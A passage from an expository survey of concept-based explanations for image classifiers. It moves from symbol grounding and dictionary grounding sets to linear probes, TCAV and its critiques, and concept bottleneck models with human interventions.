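| animal | something with hair | hair |
| hair | what an animal has on it | animal |
| stripe | a band | band |
| band | a stripe | stripe |

To turn the dictionary into a graph, we draw an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. Three pairs of words define each other:

$$\text{stripe} \rightleftarrows \text{band} \qquad \text{animal} \rightleftarrows \text{hair} \qquad \text{horse} \rightleftarrows \text{mane}$$

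The remaining arrows run from "animal" to "horse", from "hair" to "mane", and from "horse" and "stripe" to "zebra".

A word is *definable* from a set $U$ if every word in its definition either belongs to $U$ or is itself definable from $U$. $U$ is a *grounding set* if every word outside it is definable from it. For example, a child who has learned just three words, "stripe", "animal" and "horse", by looking at things can then use a dictionary to learn "band" from "stripe", "hair" from "animal", "mane" from "hair" and "horse", and finally "zebra".

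Two words would be too few, because the graph has three separate loops, and a learner who knows no word in a loop can't learn any of its words by looking them up. A learner who knows a word in every loop can always find an unknown word whose definition contains only known words, until every word is known. So a grounding set is any set that contains at least one word from every loop. In this dictionary, the smallest grounding sets contain one word from each pair, so there are eight of them, one of which is "band", "hair" and "mane".

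In a real dictionary the loops are long and tangled, and no known method finds the smallest set quickly for every graph. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues simplified the problem by ignoring grammar and keeping only the first meaning of each word. In the simplified Cambridge learners' dictionary, 373 of the 25,132 words were enough to define all the others. In the simplified Longman dictionary, 452 of 31,026 were enough. The publishers of both had meant to write every definition from a fixed vocabulary of 2,000 words, but did not quite keep to it. For two larger dictionaries, Merriam-Webster and WordNet, several days of computing gave approximate answers of 1,396 words out of 91,388 and 1,094 out of 85,195. Each set is about 1.5% of its dictionary or a little less.

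These figures are rough. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* (2025) explains that the earlier studies used each word's first definition to avoid deciding which sense of a word was meant in each definition. Learning English from 373 words and a dictionary would also be very hard, and Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues say only that it would work in principle.

The dictionaries also have a core, a set of words defined using only other words in the set. In the toy example the core is "stripe", "band", "animal" and "hair". Knowing the core isn't enough to learn the rest of the dictionary, even though people learn core words younger and use them more often. A child who knew all four of these words still couldn't work out "horse" or "mane" from their definitions, and the same is true of the cores of real dictionaries. The smallest grounding sets include some words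 from the core and some from outside it, and every dictionary has a vast number of these sets. So nothing about the dictionary makes "stripe" a more basic word than "band", and which of them needs examples depends on which other words the learner already knows.

A dictionary reader can learn some words from their definitions, but the concepts in a concept bottleneck model (CBM) don't usually define one another, so each has to be grounded directly in images. Only the classes, which the model predicts from the concepts, can be grounded indirectly through them.

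### Meaning without a teacher

In their 2005 review of fifteen years of work on Harnad's problem, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi require that a solution build no meanings into the system at the start and bring none in from outside. They call this the zero semantical commitment condition. Harnad's own proposal has trouble meeting it, because the corrections that train his network come from somebody who already knows which animals are horses. Any concept detector that learns from labelled pictures has the same trouble.

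For an explanation, though, relying on human labels is hardly a fault. A person who reads that the model detected "striped" wants the word to mean what it means in English, and the labels are meant to supply that meaning. A detector that formed its categories with no human influence could satisfy Taddeo and Floridi's requirement and still be useless to that reader.

Luc Steels argued in 2008 that the symbol grounding problem had been solved, citing experiments in which robots with cameras invented words for colours. One robot chooses a colour sample and utters a word, the other guesses which sample it was, and both adjust their words and colour categories if the guess is wrong. Over many rounds they settle on a shared vocabulary that no person gave them. One can object that people still designed the game and decided what counts as winning. But even if Steels is right, the robots' words need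 not match any English colour word, so grounding a machine's symbols doesn't guarantee that a human name fits the categories they refer to.

Older programs computed with symbols, while modern networks compute with lists of numbers called vectors. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that Harnad's worry still applies, because going from one vector to another is no better than going from one dictionary entry to another. The paper distinguishes five things that people call grounding. Four connect a representation to something whose own meaning needs explaining: a sensory image, other words, an understanding between speakers, or a store of recorded facts. Only *referential* grounding, which connects a representation to a thing in the world, answers Harnad's question.

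Coelho Mollo and Millière count Harnad's solution among the failures because, they say, it ties words to sensory representations but leaves those representations unconnected to the world. This seems slightly unfair. Harnad describes the link between a categorical representation and its objects as causal, and as the result of a history of dealing with those objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière's own account is quite similar. They require, first, that an inner state carry information about something through a causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire, and that the system use the state because of that information. They also require that evolution, learning or training have preserved the state because it carries that information. That history gives the state a function, which makes error possible. A brain cell whose function is to detect edges makes an error when it responds to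 an illusory edge, but smoke without fire is not an error, because smoke does not have the function of indicating fire.

They spend most of their paper arguing that language models can meet these conditions despite learning only from text, for example when developers train them further on human judgements of factual accuracy. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) accepts that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

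Another proposal relies on structure alone. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) discusses Anders Søgaard's suggestion that the vectors of a language model are arranged in the same way as our representations of the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that matching arrangements are too easy to find. For instance, three vectors at equal distances from one another would match three equally different colours just as well as three equally different animals. They think a shared structure can help fix a meaning, but only together with causes and a history.

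Image input alone does not ground a model's concepts. In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that a model that receives images still needs the right training for its states to represent anything beyond patterns of pixels.

### Four demands and three detectors

For a detector called "striped", the demand for grounding could be any of these:

- Symbol grounding: the score means something through its connection to the world, and would do so even if nobody interpreted it.
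- Visual grounding: the part of the picture that a person would point to as evidence of stripes is what drives the score.
- Concept alignment: the detector responds to what "striped" means to people.
- A mechanistic account: somebody can describe how simpler parts of the network compute the score.

A stripe detector connected to a camera might fire on zebras and also on picket fences. The camera connects the detector causally to the world, but the meaning of its score, if it has one, depends on its training. If the training pictures included fences labeled "not striped", the detector's function is to pick out stripes, and it makes an error each time it fires on a fence. If the training pictures included no fences, one could equally say that its function is to pick out alternating light and dark bars, in which case firing on fences is correct and only the name "stripe detector" is wrong.

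Harnad discusses a similar case from the philosopher Saul Kripke. People might have first applied the word "gold" to fool's gold and only later found features that picked out the real metal. Harnad thinks "gold" would still have been the right word for what they had been looking for all along. But people can keep checking and correct themselves, unlike a finished classifier, whose detector is fixed.

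On a zebra photograph, the fence detector is visually grounded, since painting out the animal's stripes would lower the "striped" score. It may also be simple enough for a complete mechanistic account, perhaps as a filter that compares the brightness of neighbouring strips. But it isn't aligned, because English speakers don't call a picket fence striped. A reader who trusts the name will expect a brown horse behind a fence to get a low "striped" score, but the score will be high, and the model may well classify the horse as a zebra.

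The second detector is stipulated to agree with people about stripes in every possible picture, so it is aligned, but nobody can explain how it works. It is also visually grounded, at least if people's verdicts depend on the evidence they would point to. The possible pictures include those in which someone has painted over the flank, or changed everything except the flank, so the detector's score has to rise and fall with the same parts of the picture that people rely on. If it also got this way through training on stripes, it meets Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions for symbol grounding and lacks only a mechanistic account.

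An explanation that cites this detector would be true in the ordinary sense of its words and would support correct predictions about painted zebras and fences. We rely on people in much the same way. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues describe teaching someone the word "ochre" by showing them things that are and aren't ochre. This works even if neither person knows how the eye and brain sort colours. Likewise, a witness can report a striped animal without explaining how vision works.

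No actual detector comes with a guarantee of this kind, so a mechanistic account might be useful as evidence of alignment. It could reveal a dependence that the test pictures did not, such as one on the shape of a zebra's head. The critic had a different reason for wanting such an account, claiming that the concept explains nothing until somebody has explained it.

The third case reverses the second. Suppose researchers can completely describe how a circuit (a group of connected neurons) works, but the property it detects has no name. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this a serious possibility. They suggest that the contents of a network's states may be partly or wholly "alien", because training rewards the network for tracking whatever helps with its task, however odd the resulting categories. The circuit could still satisfy their two conditions, so its score could have a meaning of its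 own. The question of alignment doesn't arise, because there is no human usage for the circuit to match. Nor does the question of visual grounding, because nobody knows what would count as evidence for the property.

A reader learns almost nothing from "The model answered 'zebra' because property 417 was present", however well the researchers understand the circuit. The reader needs a word for the property, which may be easy to supply. English speakers had no word for pleasure in another person's misfortune, as Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues point out, so they borrowed "Schadenfreude", and a short definition made it usable. If property 417 turns out to be a row of dark bands that narrow towards one end, researchers can say so and coin a term. If no definition works, they can show examples, as with "ochre". Either way, the name will fit if they have described the circuit's behaviour correctly,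 because they chose it to match that behaviour. The mechanistic account may help them find the description, but a list of the circuit's weights doesn't describe anything in a photograph.

Symbol grounding matters least of the four demands to someone reading an explanation. Harnad mentions a thermostat that turns on a furnace below 70 degrees. Nobody thinks the reading means anything to the thermostat, but "the furnace came on because the thermostat registered 68" is still a good explanation. It stops being a good explanation if the thermostat hangs over a radiator and registers the wrong temperature, but alignment is supposed to rule out that kind of failure.

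### Similarities of similarities

In *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, Lopes (2023) argues that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common kind of image network, can't have concepts because the attempt to say what their concepts mean never ends. A CNN slides small filters over an image to find local patterns, then combines those into larger ones. Lopes accepts Cameron Buckner's view that CNNs form general ideas the way the British empiricists thought people do, by registering what things have in common and leaving out how they differ. Edmund Husserl criticized that theory of the mind in his *Logical Investigations*, and Lopes applies the same criticism to CNNs.

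The argument uses three objects: a red triangle (A), a red square (B) and a green triangle (C). A resembles B in one respect and C in another. To have the concept "red", a network must group A with B in the right respect, so something has to determine which respect that is. If the network has only similarities, it can determine this only by comparing the resemblance between A and B with the resemblances between earlier pairs. But the respect in which those pairs resembled each other would have to come from still earlier resemblances. This regress never reaches redness itself. Lopes also argues, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor did, that the explanation is circular. To say that two contents are similar, one must already be able to say what it is for them to be the same, so similarity can't explain sameness.

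For Lopes, a concept must have exactly the same content each time it is used, and it must be able to combine with logical terms such as "not", "every" and "the same as". A network might recognise photographs of a baseball player very reliably and still represent only a category of similar pictures, rather than one man who appears in all of them. Lopes proposes adding a language of thought, a system of discrete mental symbols that combine by rules. Statistical learning would let the mind recognise cats or triangles well enough to activate the symbol CAT or TRIANGLE, and the symbol would supply the exact content.

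Husserl's objection is a good one against overall similarity. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, one that responds to red and one that responds to triangles, and the activations are $(1,1)$ for image A, $(1,0)$ for image B and $(0,1)$ for image C. A is at distance 1 from both B and C, so we can't tell from the distances that A shares its colour with B and its shape with C. Lopes finds this kind of similarity in the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an influential CNN. The paper treats two images as similar for the network if their activations are close together. But that was a way of inspecting AlexNet after training, and a concept detector doesn't have to work by distance.

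A simple detector multiplies the activations $z$ by fixed weights $w$ and adds up the results, giving $s = w \cdot z$. With weights $(1,0)$, A and B both score 1, and C scores 0. The weights determine the respect in which A and B are alike, and applying them requires no earlier comparison. Setting them during training didn't require a prior grasp of redness either. So the claim that each similarity depends on an earlier one is false of this detector.

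Lopes's account of pooling has the same weakness. In the version that Buckner emphasises, a pooling unit takes the largest of several neighbouring activations, for example 0.9 out of 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4. This discards the exact position of a pattern, but the weights of the filter before it have already determined which pattern is detected.

Lopes could answer that calling the first neuron "red" assumes what is in dispute. The weights guarantee only that the neuron responds to whatever the training pictures had in common, which may be only roughly red, and people who already had the concept "red" chose the labels. Both points are true, and they may show that the network's concepts are approximate or depend on ours, but neither approximation nor dependence is a regress. A concept-based explanation can also work with less than Lopes asks for, because its reader already has the concept "striped",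 including its logic, and needs the detector only to track it. Lopes allows that researchers with modest aims may drop the strict conditions on concepts, but thinks this will satisfy them only for a time.

Even if Lopes's argument succeeded, it would concern a different regress from the demand to explain every detector. The why-regress can be benign, because each detection has its score and its effects on the class whether or not anybody explains it. In Lopes's regress, each content is supposed to consist in earlier contents, as a word's meaning would if it came only from other words in the dictionary. That regress would be vicious, because an endless series would leave "striped" with no content for an explanation to cite.

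The two problems also need different solutions. A complete account of the weights would explain how the network computes its "striped" score, but Lopes could still ask what makes it a score for stripes. A language of thought would give Lopes the exact content STRIPED, but it would not explain how the network computes the score that activates the symbol.

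## Probes and concept activation vectors

A trained classifier usually has no output labelled "striped", so an analyst who wants a "striped" score has to build one. The standard way is to leave the classifier unchanged and train a small model, called a probe, to predict from its activations whether a picture contains stripes. A concept activation vector (CAV) comes from such a probe, so it is only as informative as the probe.

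### From example pictures to a score

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get $w \cdot z + b$, and classifies the picture as striped if the total is above zero. Training adjusts the weights and the constant so that the probe classifies as many labelled pictures correctly as possible. If a layer had only two neurons, we could plot each picture's activations as a point on paper, and the probe's boundary would be a straight line between the striped pictures and the others. The weights $w$ form an arrow at right angles to that line, pointing to the striped side.

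In TCAV, Kim and colleagues fit such a probe to separate striped pictures from random ones at one layer, and the arrow, rescaled to length 1, is the CAV $v$. To find out whether a small push along $v$ would raise a photograph's "zebra" score, they compute the score's gradient, which lists how fast the score would rise if each activation rose slightly. The dot product of this gradient with $v$ is the photograph's sensitivity to "striped", and the TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs whose sensitivity is positive. If $g_{\text{zebra}}$ is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the "zebra" score, the sensitivity is

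$$S(x) = v \cdot \nabla g_{\text{zebra}}(h(x)).$$

Suppose the layer has two neurons and the vector for "striped" is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. For one zebra photograph the gradient is $(2, -1)$, so the sensitivity is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times (-1) = 0.4$. For another the gradient is $(0.5, -1)$, so the sensitivity is $0.3 - 0.8 = -0.5$. Moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the "zebra" score of the first photograph and lower that of the second. If these were the only two photographs, the TCAV score would be 0.5. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 0.0004 counts as much as one of 0.4.

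Any two sets of pictures will yield a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5. Li describes a version that needs only about ten random sets and compares the scores for "striped" with those of random vectors, which the analyst makes by replacing the striped pictures with a random set. In one of Kim and colleagues' networks, "dotted" got a high score for "zebra" at one layer but failed the test. But passing the test shows only that a vector has a consistent relation to the class. If most of the striped pictures showed animals in dry grass, a vector that represented the grass could pass too.

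A straight line may also be the wrong kind of boundary. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) consider a network that sorts pictures into tigers, zebras, lions and cows. If the four classes form clusters at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras at opposite corners, a line can separate any one class from the rest, but no line can separate the two striped animals from the two plain ones. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead fit a curved boundary, based on how close an activation is to those of the example pictures, and call the area inside it a concept activation region. TCAR, their replacement for the TCAV score, is the share of zebra photographs whose activations fall inside the region for "striped".

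The curved boundaries classified new pictures more accurately, especially in later layers. On bird photographs, TCAR scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of each species' pictures that people had labelled with the concept, compared with 0.52 for TCAV scores. TCAV even associated American crows with yellow wings. But this comparison favours TCAR, because TCAR measures whether a concept is present in a class, while TCAV is meant to measure whether it affects the network's answer. A network's answer could be unaffected by a feature that every bird of a species has, and TCAR would still give that feature a high score because it doesn't use the gradient.

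### Where the word "striped" comes from

The network's training need not have involved the word "striped". The analyst supplies the word by choosing the pictures, and Kim and colleagues see this as an advantage because people can test any concept they can illustrate. But the analyst has therefore built the detector, and its name fits only if stripes are what separates the chosen pictures from the random ones. If the striped pictures are all close-ups of fabric and the random ones are street scenes, the probe can succeed by telling close-ups from street scenes.

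A vector can pick up more than its intended concept. Kim and colleagues, for example, made a vector from pictures of CEOs and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three pictures showed pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs wear suits and ties.

A concept vector also depends on the pictures used as examples without the concept. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, made vectors for medical concepts in a network that diagnoses skin cancer. With random pictures as the contrast, the probes were right only 50–65% of the time. With pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to 60–75%. But vectors for concepts with opposite meanings, such as "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures", often resembled each other more than they resembled any other vector. The researchers suspect this happened because both concepts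 had the same contrast pictures, so both vectors may have partly represented "has vascular structures", regular or not. They concluded that the TCAV scores for these concepts were uninterpretable.

Ramaswamy and colleagues had earlier explained one scene classifier twice, using two labelled image datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. One of their methods predicts the classifier's answer from the concepts people have labelled in each image. Its main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Another method, which names single neurons, gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the dataset, including one it named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

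For each of 32 concepts, they also made one CAV from each collection. The vectors detected their concepts reasonably well, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. They suspect that differences between the collections are the cause. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. They recommend using pictures similar to those the classifier was trained on.

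Two vectors at right angles can detect the same thing. Suppose the two neurons in the earlier example always have equal activations, $z = (t, t)$. The vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ gives $1.4t$ and the vector $(0.8, -0.6)$ gives $0.2t$, so both rank every picture in the same order. But their sensitivities can have opposite signs. With the gradient $(0.5, -1)$, the first vector's sensitivity is $-0.5$ and the second's is $1.0$. So two analysts could have equally good stripe detectors and disagree about whether stripes count for or against "zebra".

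### Readable, used and correctly named

Someone who says that a network detected stripes may mean that stripes are *readable*, so that a probe can predict from the activations whether a picture has them. They may also mean that the network *uses* the information the probe picks up, so that changing this information would change the network's output. They probably also mean that the name is *correct*, so that the feature the network uses is stripes rather than something that usually appears with them.

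An accurate probe isn't enough to show even that a concept can be read from a model's activations, because a powerful probe may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on the language model ELMo. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations. Then they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech and trained probes on these labels. A probe can learn the random labels only by memorising which word has which label. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A more complex probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity.

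One could toss a coin for each bird species and label all photographs of that species "striped" or "not striped" based on the result. A probe that did well on these labels would be recognising species, and it might be relying on species for the real labels too.

Some researchers dispute how much control tasks show. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble natural language, since they require a word like "love" to be always a noun or always a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective because it scored 74.48% on random labels, although other tests had suggested it was the most selective of those compared. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the information a probe needs to predict random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats low selectivity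 as inconclusive, since the probe may or may not have exploited spurious features.

Researchers still use such controls and adapt them to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a language model's written reasoning will work when transplanted. Activations from earlier in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

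To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, another language model. A linear probe correctly identified whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have been right 59% of the time. They deleted the direction that the probe relied on, then repeated this with new probes until linear probes did no better than always giving that answer. BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%, so a probe could read the information but this part of the model didn't need it. Deleting information about broad parts of speech lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%.

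Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy was unrelated to how much deleting the property hurt BERT's performance. BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When the word to be predicted was hidden from BERT, as in its original training, deleting phrase boundaries lowered its score by between 0.8 and 1.5 points.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between what a probe can decode from a vision network and what affects the network's answer. They trained the network to count black shapes on a grid, then copied activations from a picture with two shapes into its processing of a picture with one. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from a patch containing a shape more than 90% of the time, but copying that patch's activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the count was much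 harder to read, yet copying a single patch's activations could change the answer from 1 to 2. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that a network lacks the information or doesn't use it. But copying a patch's activations transfers all the information in them, so the experiment doesn't show which information changed the answer.

A probe can also read a concept well while pointing in a direction that the network hardly uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why this happens with probes that predict a number. If we choose directions along which the activations vary independently, the probe's weight on each is

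$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda / n},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose one direction has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the target, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001, perhaps by accident. Without a penalty the weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe's vector points almost entirely along the direction that barely varies. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$, they are about 0.24 and 0.01.

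Emneby and colleagues trained such probes to read people's birth years from the language model Llama-2-7B. They then swapped the activations of two people along the probe's direction to see whether the model's predicted decade moved towards the other person's. The probe without a penalty had the lowest error at reading birth years, but after the swap the error in the predicted decade was 13.7, the same as with no swap. With the best penalty it was 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained directly on the results of swaps. The reading errors were measured on the training data, which favours the probe without a penalty, but a small network for which they had every possible input showed the same pattern. CAVs come from classifiers that answer yes or no, so the formula doesn't carry over exactly. Still, a CAV is a probe's weight vector, and it's risky to choose one only for how well it separates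 the pictures.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly found that changing features used only by the probe altered the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour, while changing some of the features used by both the probe and the model altered the reading and the behaviour. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that in Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, a full probe succeeded at every layer, but intervening had its largest effect at layer 5.

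TCAV tests whether a network uses a concept better than a plain probe does, because the gradient measures the concept's effect on the answer. It also did well in an experiment where Kim and colleagues wrote captions into the pictures and roughly knew what the networks used. The networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, however reliable the captions were, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, the picture's TCAV score and the networks' accuracy on pictures without captions both rose as the captions became less reliable.

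### Red triangles and striped leopards

Control tasks and interventions cannot show that a concept's name is correct, because pushing activations along a vector changes everything the vector encodes. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with artificial pictures of coloured, patterned shapes, so they could control which features occurred together. For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers when all combinations of colour, pattern and shape were equally common. When only triangles could be red, "red" also had a high score.

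They call this entanglement. The second network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so they think it probably didn't use red. They attribute the high score to the vectors for "red" and "triangle" having become similar. This is plausible but not conclusive, because red always indicated a triangle in those pictures, and the network might have used it as extra evidence without needing it. The "red" vector also tended to point away from "blue" and "green", so it partly meant "not blue" and "not green".

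A vector can also encode a position. Nicolson and colleagues made one vector from pictures with stripes only on the left and another from pictures with stripes only on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the left-hand vector had a high TCAV score, while the right-hand one often did no better than random vectors. Such vectors are useful for checking whether a network's output depends on where the stripes are. But an analyst who hadn't noticed that all the example stripes were on one side would mislabel the vector.

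The choice of layer also affects TCAV scores. In a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, probes for "striped" were more than 96% accurate at every layer tested. Scores from a late layer suggested that stripes count towards "tiger" and "leopard", but scores from earlier layers suggested that neither class was sensitive to stripes. Leopards have spots, so the late layer's vector may have represented patterned coats in general.

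Nicolson and colleagues prove that vectors in two layers can have exactly the same effect only if the part of the network between them has a special mathematical form, which a real network is unlikely to have. In practice, vectors from different layers usually gave the same result on whether a concept counted for or against a class. For 16 concepts and 6 classes in the ResNet-50, the results were evenly split across layers in 2.1% of cases and differed considerably in 14%. Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing vectors from several layers. If the results conflict, "the network's concept of stripes" may not refer to any one thing.

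### Does the explanation get simpler?

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that most concepts are harder to learn than the classes they explain, which casts doubt on the common expectation that an explanation will be simpler than what it explains. The class "kitchen", for example, scored 33.9%, while the five most important concepts in its explanation ranged from 24.8% for "work surface" down to 2.8% for "doorframe".

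A network may detect a kitchen more easily than a stove, since it can use the whole scene and doesn't have to find the stove. People think of the stove as simpler, because a kitchen contains a stove and much else. So the network needn't build up concepts in the order that people break them down. Someone who asks how the network recognises a kitchen, then a stove, then a burner may be asking about things it detects less and less reliably. We can't count on such a series to end in concepts so simple that they need no explanation.

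Some concepts are easier to learn than the classes they explain. "Cow", for example, scored 63.7% and helped to explain "pasture", which scored only 19.2%. Kim and colleagues found that probes for colours were accurate throughout a network, while probes for objects improved in later layers. Nicolson and colleagues' accurate probes suggest that stripes are also easy to learn. But as Ramaswamy and colleagues point out, an explanation that cites easily learned concepts can still be wrong, because the network may not use them.

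### How much of the answer the concepts explain

The concepts in an explanation may be readable, used and correctly named, and still account for only a small part of the answer. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, measure this by trying to reconstruct the model's output from the explanation alone. Their measure, called SURF, multiplies each concept score $c_k$ by the importance $\alpha_{ik}$ that the explanation gives it for class $i$, and adds up the results:

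$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, c_k.$$

SURF then compares the reconstructed scores with the model's real ones over all classes. Suppose the model gives "zebra" a probability of 0.9 and "horse" 0.1, and the reconstruction gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both favour "zebra", but half the sum of the absolute differences is 0.3, which SURF reports as an error.

To check SURF, Kumar and Ahuja first used the network's own final weights as the explanation, which should count as perfectly faithful. They then randomized the importances, and finally the concepts too. SURF's errors were zero for the first explanation and large once the importances were random. An older measure still gave a perfect score with random importances because it never used them. Another measure, which trains an additional network for the reconstruction, gave better scores to completely random explanations than to perfect ones on some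 metrics.

They then tested seven methods that find concepts without human labels, using five concepts per class. On photographs of objects, one method's reconstruction picked the same class as the model 98.9% of the time, but its probability error was 0.628, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. The best method had an error of 0.195. These errors don't show that the concepts were irrelevant, since an explanation can identify a real influence and omit others. TCAV wasn't among the methods tested, and a TCAV score isn't meant to reproduce the model's output. SURF also works only at the final layer, where simply adding up concepts is reasonable.

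Kumar and Ahuja distrust tests that delete concepts because it's unclear how to remove one concept without affecting others, and because the altered activations may be unlike any a real picture produces. The same concerns apply to Elazar and colleagues' deletions, although the comparison with random directions helps.

Adding concepts made explanations consistently more faithful for only two of the methods in Kumar and Ahuja's tests, and the improvement levelled off. It also makes explanations harder to use. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' user study, participants marked the concepts present in a picture, and the explanation's formula used them to predict which of four classes the model would choose. With 8 concepts, participants took a median of 17.4 seconds per picture, and the predictions were right 64.8% of the time. With 32 concepts, they took 46.2 seconds, and the predictions were right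 63.6% of the time. People who saw only example pictures for each class took 11.6 seconds and were right 60.0% of the time.

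## What concept scores respond to in concept bottleneck models

Researchers use a probe to look for a concept in a network that wasn't trained to represent it. A concept bottleneck model (CBM), by contrast, is trained on pictures that people have labelled with concepts, and it learns to predict each label with a separate output. The model predicts the class from these outputs, but this training doesn't by itself establish what they respond to.

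### From picture to concepts to class

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) set out the standard design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They tested it by grading arthritis in knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists work with, such as bone spurs, and by identifying the species in CUB's 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. They took an ordinary image network and resized one layer to have one neuron per concept. The part up to this layer turns a picture $x$ into concept scores $\hat{c}$, and the part after it, $f$, turns the scores into a class, often with just a weighted sum.

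There are three ways to train the two parts. In an *independent* model, the first part learns to predict the concept labels from pictures, while $f$ learns to predict the class from the labels themselves. In a *sequential* model, the first part learns in the same way, but $f$ learns from the scores that the first part produces. In a *joint* model, both parts learn together by minimising one sum,

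$$L = L_{\text{class}}(f(\hat{c}), y) + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept}}(\hat{c}_j, c_j),$$

where each $L$ on the right measures how wrong a prediction is and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

The choice of $\lambda$, the weight on the concept error, affects what the scores mean. Suppose a joint model gives a zebra photograph a probability of 0.6 for "zebra" and 0.9 for "striped", and each error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The class error is 0.51 and the concept error is 0.11. Suppose also that a change to the model's parameters would raise "zebra" to 0.7 but lower "striped" to 0.6, making the errors 0.36 and 0.51. With $\lambda = 1$, the total would rise from 0.62 to 0.87, so training avoids the change. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the total would fall from 0.51 to 0.36, so training makes the change. Koh and colleagues used 1 for the knees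 and 0.01 for the birds.

The joint bird model misclassified the species 19.9% of the time, compared with about 24% for the other two kinds of concept bottleneck model (CBM) and 17.5% for an ordinary network. All three CBMs got only about 3% of the concept labels wrong. Linear probes on the ordinary network got about 9% wrong, so building the concepts into the model made them easier to read out.

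Scores can be soft or hard. A soft score varies continuously, and may be a probability such as 0.9 or a logit, the unbounded number that the network converts into a probability. A hard score is 0 or 1. Many CBMs pass soft scores to the class predictor, even though we usually think of a concept as hard, since a beak is either curved or not.

### Correcting a score

In an intervention, a person who disagrees with a concept score overwrites it and has $f$ recompute the class. In the made-up model from earlier, the "zebra" score is four times the "striped" score plus the "has hooves" score, and the "horse" score is 2 plus the "has hooves" score. Suppose mud covers most of a zebra's stripes, and the model gives 0.3 for "striped" and 0.8 for "has hooves". It then predicts "horse", by 2.8 to 2.0. If someone who can make out the stripes sets "striped" to 1, the "zebra" score rises to 4.8 and the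 prediction changes to "zebra".

No single logit value means that a concept is present, so Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values for a present concept and the 5th for an absent one. They simulated a person correcting the concepts by copying in the true labels, which assumes that people make no mistakes. Correcting two concepts per knee reduced the typical error in the arthritis grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Independent models gained the most when all the concepts were corrected, probably because their class predictors had learned from true labels. One joint knee model that gave the concepts little weight became slightly worse.

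A successful intervention shows that the class depends on the score in the right direction, but not what the score responds to, because the intervention overwrites the detector's output. If the "striped" detector responds to dry grass, setting its score to 1 by hand will still change the predicted class from "horse" to "zebra".

### Concept embedding models

A single number per concept leaves little room for anything else the class predictor might need. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, proposed what has become the main variant of the CBM. A concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors for each concept from the picture, $\hat{c}^+$ for when the concept is present and $\hat{c}^-$ for when it is absent. It also computes a probability $\hat{p}$ that the concept is present, and passes on a mixture:

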